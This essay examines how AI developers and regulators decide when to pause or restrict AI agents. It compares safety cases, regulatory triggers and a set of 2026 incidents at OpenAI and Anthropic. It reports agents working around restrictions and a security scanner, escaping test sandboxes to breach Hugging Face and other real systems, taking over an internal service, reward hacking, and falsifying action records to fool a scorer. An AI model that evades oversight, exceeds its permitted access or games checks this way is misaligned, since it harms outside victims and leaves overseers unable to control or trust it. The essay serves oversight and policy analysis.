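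Capability thresholds make sense because it is easier to test whether a model can find security flaws than whether it would ever use them against its owner, and because a model cannot do harm beyond its abilities. A model might hide what it can do, which is a reason to treat measurements as minimums, as OpenAI does. The tiers also help with judging a record. If the agent's model can reliably evade detection, its 18 clean months count for less, and the suspicion should be nearer to 4 per cent than to 1.

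The company cannot use a capability threshold to decide how to respond to the anomalies, however, because the anomalies might not change anyone's view of what the agent can do. The other large developers' plans had the same limitation in 2025. Google DeepMind's framework, for example, included a threshold for models that could understand their situation and get around oversight so well that nobody could rule out their undermining human control.

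Anthropic's policy at that time came closer to a standard for misalignment. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison on the website LessWrong, quotes the policy's requirement for an "affirmative case" that identifies the main risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels. The requirement did not specify how much misbehaviour would defeat such a case. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026.

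Insiders made the decisions at all three companies. Anthropic referred high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board. At Google DeepMind, internal councils approved the response when tests showed a model had reached an alert threshold. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group evaluated models and reported to the company's leadership and a board committee. These groups may be expert and conscientious, but they belong to companies that lose money by withdrawing a model.

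### Making the developer prove safety

Several proposals would reverse the burden of proof, so that a system may operate only if its developer shows that it is safe. *Affirmative safety* (2024) applies this idea to advanced AI. A regulator would list the main risks and set a maximum probability for each, and the developer would have to present evidence that each risk is below its maximum. The suggested maximum for a widespread loss of control over AI systems is 1 in 100,000. The figures are illustrative and do not specify a period, so 1 in 100,000 could mean per day or per century.

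This approach follows the regulation of industries such as nuclear power. Designers of American reactors must show that the expected frequency of core damage is below once in 10,000 years. Reactor engineers can support such a figure because they understand a reactor's parts and how those parts fail. AI developers understand much less about the inner workings of a model.

*Affirmative safety* calls for three kinds of evidence: behavioural evidence from a model's outputs, cognitive evidence from its internal workings, and developmental evidence from its training. Good behaviour alone would not be enough, because it may be strategic. In one proposed test, developers would receive models that behave identically in the chosen situations, some of them trained to disobey when nobody is paying attention. They would have to identify the deceptive models from their internals alone. The lie detectors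 that Cooney and colleagues tested would probably fail this test, given how the detectors did on models trained to lie.

A maximum of 1 in 100,000 would be very hard to meet with a clean record. Suppose the company applied that limit to the chance that its own agent is covertly disobedient, and initially put that chance at 5 per cent. Its checks would have to expose all but one in about 5,300 disobedient agents before 18 clean months could lower the probability that far. If the checks exposed four in five, 18 clean months would lower it only to 1 per cent.

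A safety case is a more flexible way to put the burden of proof on the developer. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as "structured, defensible arguments" that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used them long before AI developers did. In a typical safety case, the developer states a main claim, divides it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. The developer can include a numerical limit but can also rely on safeguards, for example by arguing that an agent could do little damage even if it disobeyed.

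*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and it counts training as part of development. In September 2026, OpenAI called for safety cases before frontier training continues. Requiring developers to show safety this early makes sense because a new model may have access to a developer's code and computers long before any customer uses it.

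### One anomaly in a safety case

The same evidence can leave an accusation unproven and still defeat a safety case. Suppose the company would accuse its agent of disobedience only if the probability of disobedience were at least 95 per cent, and would accept a safety case only if that probability were below 2 per cent. Before the anomalies, the probability is 1 per cent, so the safety case succeeds. The first anomaly raises it to about 5 per cent, which is far too low for an accusation, but the supplier can no longer show that the agent is safe enough.

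The nine-day examination of backups and access records could restore the case. If it clears this agent, the probability of disobedience falls from 5 per cent to about 0.3 per cent.

An anomaly can also defeat a safety case by showing that one of the case's smaller claims is false, even if it doesn't make disobedience any more likely. An innocent explanation that would help the agent against an accusation may make no difference to the safety case. If a clean-up script deleted the log, the agent did nothing wrong, but the supplier can no longer claim that the logs are complete. Each of the four anomalies contradicts a claim that a safety case for the agent might well contain.

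| Claim in the safety case | Anomaly that contradicts it | A repair that works whatever the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Staff have a log of everything the agent does | The missing log | Copy each log to storage that neither the agent nor the script can change |
| The agent can open only the folders it needs | The folder outside its assignment | Block access to all other folders |
| Staff can rely on the agent's test results | The report of a test that never ran | Have a separate program run the tests |
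| The agent cannot weaken the monitoring | The changed setting | Remove its permission to change that software |

The company can make any of these repairs without finding out what the agent intended. It can therefore resume work sooner than if it had to settle the accusation first, although it would still want to know whether the agent is looking for other weaknesses.

If a safety case depends on all its claims, as the accusation about the deleted log does, one doubtful claim weakens the whole case. A well-designed case includes spare safeguards, so it still holds if one claim fails.

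*Affirmative safety* supports this attitude to anomalies by citing the physicist Richard Feynman on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. On earlier shuttle flights, hot gas had damaged seals in the booster rockets without causing a disaster. Feynman called such events "warnings that something is wrong". He thought the earlier successes did not guarantee safety, because nobody fully understood why the seals were not behaving as their designers had expected.

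His argument is persuasive for a shuttle, but a company that followed it strictly would often stop sound agents. If a sound agent produces an innocent event that looks like an anomaly about once every nine months, and each event stops it for nine days, it will be idle for about 12 days a year. Across 10,000 companies, agents with nothing wrong would be stopped about 13,000 times a year. This may be acceptable for an agent that controls irreplaceable data, but for most other work, removing the permission involved and letting the agent continue would be better.

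Safety cases also depend on the honesty and effort of the people who write them. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared its safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown successfully for about 30 years. Their work became a paperwork exercise and missed serious dangers. Shifting the burden of proof achieves little if the people who judge the proof accept a good record instead.

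One precaution is to specify in advance what would invalidate the case. When OpenAI accepts a model's risks, it documents its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons may no longer hold. If the company had written that its case would lapse if the agent changed the monitoring software, the fourth anomaly would have led to a review automatically, before anyone could explain it away.

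### Acting while the evidence is weak

The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI systems develop quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act early may adopt useless or unnecessary rules, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. The report's first edition, in 2025, noted that two kinds of policy might ease the dilemma. Governments could prepare measures in advance and apply them when new evidence of risk appears, or they could require evidence of safety, such as a safety case, before a system is released.

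Supporters of prepared measures disagree about what evidence should trigger them. One proposal is to withdraw a model after a single clear attempt at serious harm. This rule is simple, but it would not apply to the agent, because none of its anomalies is a clear attempt at anything.

Another proposal is to act on an accumulated pattern, as Schauer and Zeckhauser's recorder does with stored complaints. This can detect a cautious agent that never does anything flagrant, but it has all the difficulties of adding up weak signs. A developer that wanted to keep its model in service could dispute every likelihood ratio, but it would have less room to dispute a clear attempt at serious harm. A company can use both rules, withdrawing a model at once for a flagrant act and keeping a tally of lesser ones.

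A third idea is an early-warning body that collects weak signals from many companies. Suppose 100 companies each use the same model as much as the company in the example does, and report every event that looks like one of the four anomalies in that example. Together they would send about three reports a week if the model is sound, and about 13 if it is disposed to disobey and produces such events five times as often. The body could notice the difference within a week or two.

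News of one dramatic incident could inflate the count of reports by making staff everywhere search harder, so the body should compare each model with others doing similar work. It should also keep individual reports confidential, because companies may refuse to report if competitors or journalists can see what they send. A rise in reports would justify an inquiry, but not by itself a public finding against the model.

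The EU's scientific panel could perform part of this role, though it is better placed to act on a pattern than to discover one. The European Commission's *Recital 163* describes the panel's alerts as a way to trigger follow-ups such as investigations. But a majority of the panel must already suspect a concrete risk to the Union before it issues an alert, and Article 73 does not require companies to report harmless anomalies.

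The table lists existing and proposed triggers. The New York entry gives the 2025 wording, and the Anthropic and Google DeepMind entries describe their 2025 plans.

| Trigger | Required belief | Measure | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: serious incident with a high-risk system | A causal link or its "reasonable likelihood"; suspicion is enough after a death | Report within 2, 10 or 15 days | The provider |
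| EU: AI system that may endanger people | "Sufficient reason to consider" it a risk | Evaluation | National authority |
| EU: system that breaks the Act | A finding of non-compliance | Correction, withdrawal or recall | National authority |
| EU: possible breach involving a provider's own model | "Reasonable grounds to suspect" | Investigation | AI Office |
| EU: general-purpose model that may be dangerous | "Reason to suspect" a concrete risk | Alert | Majority of the scientific panel |
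| EU: systemic risk after an evaluation | "Serious and substantiated concern" | Mitigation | European Commission |
| EU: restriction or recall of a general-purpose model | None stated beyond "necessary and appropriate" | Restriction, withdrawal or recall | European Commission |
| California: critical safety incident | Discovery of the incident | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | The developer |
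| New York: safety incident | Knowledge, or facts that support a reasonable belief | Report within 72 hours | The developer |
| OpenAI: dangerous capability | Inability to rule it out | More safeguards, or no deployment | OpenAI's leadership, with advice from its safety group |
| OpenAI: possible safety incident | No stated level | Investigation and containment | OpenAI's response teams |
| Google DeepMind: alert threshold | Test results that reach the threshold | Response plan | Internal councils |
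| Anthropic: risk from misaligned goals | A case that the risk is acceptable | Safeguards | Anthropic, with its board and trust in high-risk cases |
| Proposal: affirmative safety | Evidence that each risk is below a set maximum | Permission to develop or deploy | Regulator |
| Proposal: safety case | A defensible argument that the system is safe enough | Permission to develop or deploy | Developer or regulator |
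| Proposal: one clear attempt at serious harm | Near certainty about a single act | Withdrawal | Developer or regulator |
| Proposal: accumulated pattern | A combined probability above a set threshold | Restriction, then a hearing | Recorder or reviewer |
| Proposal: early-warning body | None for a single report | Inquiry when reports increase | The body itself |

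## How have AI developers acted on such evidence?

Developers' frameworks do not specify how much odd behaviour justifies a pause, so their past actions are the best guide to the standard they apply. In 2026, models at both OpenAI and Anthropic went beyond the limits of their tests, and both companies had to decide what to stop and for how long. Several of the models were too new to have much of a record, and staff had come to trust mainly the closed environment around the models.

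### OpenAI's long-running model

Around May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry. The company had designed the model to work alone for very long periods. During limited use by staff, it did things that the existing evaluations had not revealed.

In one incident, a model was working on a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had been told to post the results only to Slack, but the benchmark's rules required participants to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour getting past the restrictions that should have kept it from posting to GitHub, then followed the benchmark's rules. Earlier models had given up when they met these restrictions. The conflicting instructions are a plausible innocent explanation for the attempt to publish,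 but not for the hour spent getting past the restrictions.

In another incident, a security scanner blocked the model's attempt to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem, and the model worked around the scanner. It wrote in its reasoning, and told the user, that it was trying to get around the scanner. Unlike the company with the missing log, staff therefore did not have to guess the model's intention.

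OpenAI paused access after several such incidents, though it has not said when. It then used the incidents to build new tests, retrained the model and added a monitor that can interrupt a session. Before restoring limited access, it replayed a small set of the old cases with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity.

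That judgement is open to question. In one of the "low-severity" cases, the model tried to clear stuck processes with a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop. The command did no damage only because it timed out. The attempt matters more than the outcome for predicting what the model will do next. A replay is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a model may not repeat an act even if the safeguards have no effect.

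When OpenAI published its account on 20 July, several weeks after restoring access, it had observed no further serious circumvention. The same day, its investigators found evidence that other OpenAI agents had broken into another company's systems.

### The Hugging Face breach

The other company was Hugging Face, which runs an online repository of AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI sells, but a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August.

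| Date in 2026 | What the agents did or others reported | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Agents in training left one another messages on a shared internal service, then reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed some of this in late May |
| 27 June | A security tool reported suspicious activity in the research network | On-call staff traced it to the test and advised that the test need not stop |
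| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashed the shared service | Staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control, shut the service down and revoked their credentials |
| 7 July | | OpenAI resumed cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again | |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not know |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a breach | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
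| 19 July | A security tool reported unusual activity, and agents gained control of some OpenAI systems | Staff began stopping the test |
| 20–21 July | | OpenAI connected the two incidents, told Hugging Face and announced its involvement |
| 23–25 July | | OpenAI shut down the prototype and related models, and stopped training them |

By 27 June, staff had established that agents were using the service as a message board and as a route into the network. They still had to decide what this implied and whether to stop the test. Stopping it needlessly would have done little damage, since staff could have restarted it later, so a small probability of serious harm would have justified stopping.

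The staff's decision was partly excusable because agents are supposed to hack in ExploitGym. Apparent hacking is therefore less surprising during that test than during ordinary work, and its likelihood ratio is lower. A fair judgment of their decision would also depend on how many similar alerts had proved harmless.

The decision to resume tests on 7 July is harder to defend. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the message board or understand its significance. But another team had seen agents using it in late May, and on-call staff had identified it only eight days earlier. Different people at OpenAI therefore held separate parts of the evidence.

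OpenAI also treated the incident as a fault in the service. It closed the known routes and rebuilt the software, which happened to erase the agents' messages. But the prototype had trained while the message board existed, and OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing their surroundings. Rebuilding the service could not remove a tendency the model had already learned. Agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart. The makers of the Therac-25 had made a similar mistake with their redesigned switch.

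OpenAI discovered almost by accident that it was responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the company asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that OpenAI had found during its own investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. The delay allowed agents to read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, six days after the attack. These included credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

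Once OpenAI found out, it blocked the test, locked the prototype's weights in restricted storage, stopped training models derived from it, and delayed its largest kind of training run. It set no single date for lifting these measures. Instead, it is restoring models one use at a time, with limits on their network access and extra monitoring. In late August it was also still delaying the release of its next model, Astra.

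### Anthropic's measures before and after July

Anthropic took its earliest measures of the year before it knew of any breach. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how, in February, the company discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview after staff noticed signs of reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the task as intended. The model was adding notes to "the reviewer" even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and was adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic returned to an earlier copy of the model and changed the tasks in which it had learned these habits.

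In April the company froze all changes to its training tasks for about a month. Staff were producing tasks faster than they could check them. They had also found that some training had accidentally graded the model's written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide what it is really thinking. During the freeze they found problems in over 10 per cent of the tasks, and put each one back into use only after fixing it.

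The earliest of three breaches also happened in April, but Anthropic did not discover it until July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that OpenAI's announcement on 21 July led Anthropic to search its own records. The review began on 23 July. That day, staff found transcripts in which a model might have reached the internet, and they immediately stopped all cybersecurity tests. By the next day they had identified all three breaches, and on 27 July they notified the affected organisations. They reached two of the three, neither of which had noticed anything. Anthropic published its findings on 30 July.

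Anthropic had been running such tests for 17 months, almost as long as the company in the example had used its agent. Until July, its record was also clean only because nobody had noticed a violation. For most tests, software had reviewed just a sample of the transcripts. When Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs, it found six that involved a breach. A random 1 per cent sample of those transcripts would have had only a 6 per cent chance of including any of the six, and a 10 per cent sample would have had a 47 per cent chance.

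The models had an unusually good excuse. Anthropic's instructions told them that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm, the connection was open. They also reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company's systems, and never stopped the attack because of it.
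- Claude Mythos 5 considered whether publishing a malicious program would be a real attack, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. Fifteen real computers ran the program.
- An unreleased research model concluded that its target was real and stopped.

Anthropic sees a hint here that newer models behave better, but warns that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

The company lifted its measures in stages. By the end of August, internal and external cybersecurity tests were running again with stronger isolation and monitoring, and most training had resumed. The company had paused the riskier training tasks for several weeks, and some were still waiting for manual review or better monitoring software.

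### What made developers act

The table compares the main measures by the evidence behind them and the harm that had already happened.

| Measure | Evidence that prompted it | Harm by then |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic discards three days of training | Repeated signs of reward hacking | None known |
| Anthropic freezes changes to training tasks | Many flawed tasks, and accidental grading of a model's reasoning | None known |
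| OpenAI pauses the long-running model | Several incidents | An unauthorised public post |
| OpenAI rebuilds its shared service | An outage, then signs of a takeover | Damage to its own systems |
| Anthropic stops cybersecurity tests | Transcripts that suggested internet access | Three breaches, not yet confirmed |
| OpenAI shuts down the prototype | Attacks on two companies' systems | Serious |

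Both companies responded to patterns of minor signs when the remedy caused little disruption, such as three days of lost training, and affected only their own work. The broadest measures followed grave events, and OpenAI took its broadest measures only after serious harm. The pause of the long-running model is the closest parallel to the case of the company with four anomalies, because OpenAI acted on several incidents before any of them had caused much damage.

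On 27 June, OpenAI let its test continue despite evidence of misconduct. On 23 July, Anthropic stopped every cybersecurity test on weaker evidence, because a model might have reached the internet. Part of the difference is that by 23 July a disclosure had made it widely known that an AI agent could leave a test and attack a real company. That raised the prior probability of such an incident, so weaker evidence was enough to justify stopping.

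In most of these cases, developers restricted the model before establishing what it was disposed to do. They stopped the activity and studied the causes afterwards, which is how an interim measure should work. Their conclusions about the model's dispositions sometimes changed. On 30 July, Anthropic called its breaches closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. A month later, it also named two faults in the models that it already knew about from earlier tests: motivated reasoning about whether their surroundings were real, and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

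OpenAI identified four tendencies behind its own incident: reward hacking, persisting at seemingly impossible tasks, communicating without authorisation and adopting other agents' goals. All four depended heavily on the situation. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was thus about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

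In preliminary experiments described in the technical report, the models' tendency to attack outside systems fell to less than 1 per cent of its previous level when OpenAI gave them the instructions and software that its customers' versions use. A product's good record can therefore be poor evidence of how the same model behaves in a test without safeguards, and a breach in such a test is weaker evidence against the product.

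Anthropic tried to test one possible cause of its incidents by training a model on 80 flawed tasks that rewarded cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, while the version from before that training and several of Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. This is good evidence that rewarding cheating can make a model more likely to do harm in general, but weaker evidence that the public models are safe, since Claude models had already attacked real systems in real tests. Anthropic concludes only that flawed tasks may have contributed to the incidents.

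### What outsiders could check

OpenAI invited three outsiders to examine the Hugging Face attack, two from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that they worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits and received about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted. About 1,200 agents had used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

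OpenAI had described looking up solutions as a primary cause of the attack on Hugging Face, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the answers. The agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. This is more worrying than copying answers because it targets the process meant to detect cheating. OpenAI agrees that worries about the scorer kept many agents going, but says its scorer never made the check they feared.

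The outside team also found that agents had deliberately falsified parts of the record of their actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, always on a small scale. According to the technical report, however, OpenAI observed no tampering that affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both findings may be correct if those logs accurately preserve false output from an agent. Either way, investigators cannot assume that a transcript accurately describes what an agent did.

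In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) adds that agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer. This makes the falsified records less alarming but no more reliable.

The investigation had narrow limits. OpenAI chose the period it covered and could remove non-public information from the published report, although Wijk and colleagues state that they disclosed any removal important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Because the transcripts were so long, the team had to rely on AI agents, which it calls "often-unreliable", for much of the analysis. Most of this work used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack.

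Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected how they drafted and edited the report, though they stand by its conclusions. This disclosure is useful because readers can use it to judge where the report may be restrained.

The most important omission is that nobody outside OpenAI assessed why staff let the test continue on 27 June or resumed testing on 7 July. This was because the outside team's remit did not include the company's safeguards, its handling of the incident, the earlier events in training or the later attack on OpenAI's systems. OpenAI says it is still reviewing those decisions itself.

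Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, also notes that OpenAI has not published the exact instructions it gave the agents. The wording matters because a badly worded instruction is one of the most common innocent explanations for odd behaviour, and Anthropic accepts that its own instructions contributed to its breaches.

Outsiders had checked less of Anthropic's account by the end of August. The company worked with the testing firm, which had a stake in the outcome because the open connection was in its environment. Anthropic was still planning an independent review by METR. According to The Decoder, METR wants all developers to log such incidents systematically and to investigate the underlying "motives" in the worst ones and how they arose, preferably with independent researchers.

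### Too late, or too far?

The complaint that OpenAI acted too late has strong support, even allowing for hindsight, since the company concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The first observation by staff came more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and the alert of 27 June came two weeks before it. On 5 July, staff already had evidence that agents had taken over an internal service. In August, according to Axios, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, and other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve documents.

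Anthropic's brief halt to all its cybersecurity tests was reasonable, because on 23 July staff were still searching for breaches and did not know how many they would find. It soon resumed its internal tests. There are also reasons to think that the pauses went too far. Developers run these tests to learn what a model can do and which safeguards it needs, and they learn nothing while the tests are off. Only six runs had involved a breach, and the immediate cause was an open connection that Anthropic could have closed.

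OpenAI's treatment of the prototype is more questionable. Locking up the weights prevented further attacks and preserved the evidence, but it also stopped the outside investigators from questioning the model that had caused most of the damage. They could read what the model had done, but they could not change the conditions to see whether it would act the same way again, which is the best way to study a disposition. Supervised access in a sealed environment would have carried some risk, but it might have revealed much more.

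On 27 June the test continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. OpenAI's main remedy for acting too late is to reverse this burden of proof. Monitors now read the agents' reasoning and alert staff to suspicious activity. The company expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too favourable, because the company improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident.

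The new rule will also stop some legitimate work. Suppose the monitors raise 20 severe but false alerts a day, and staff need more than half an hour to clear a quarter of them. The rule would interrupt legitimate work five times a day, and staff would soon be under pressure to clear alerts faster. Something similar has already happened at Anthropic, where human reviewers dismissed some correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, and the tasks stayed in use. The company is now making warnings harder to dismiss and trying to make them more accurate.
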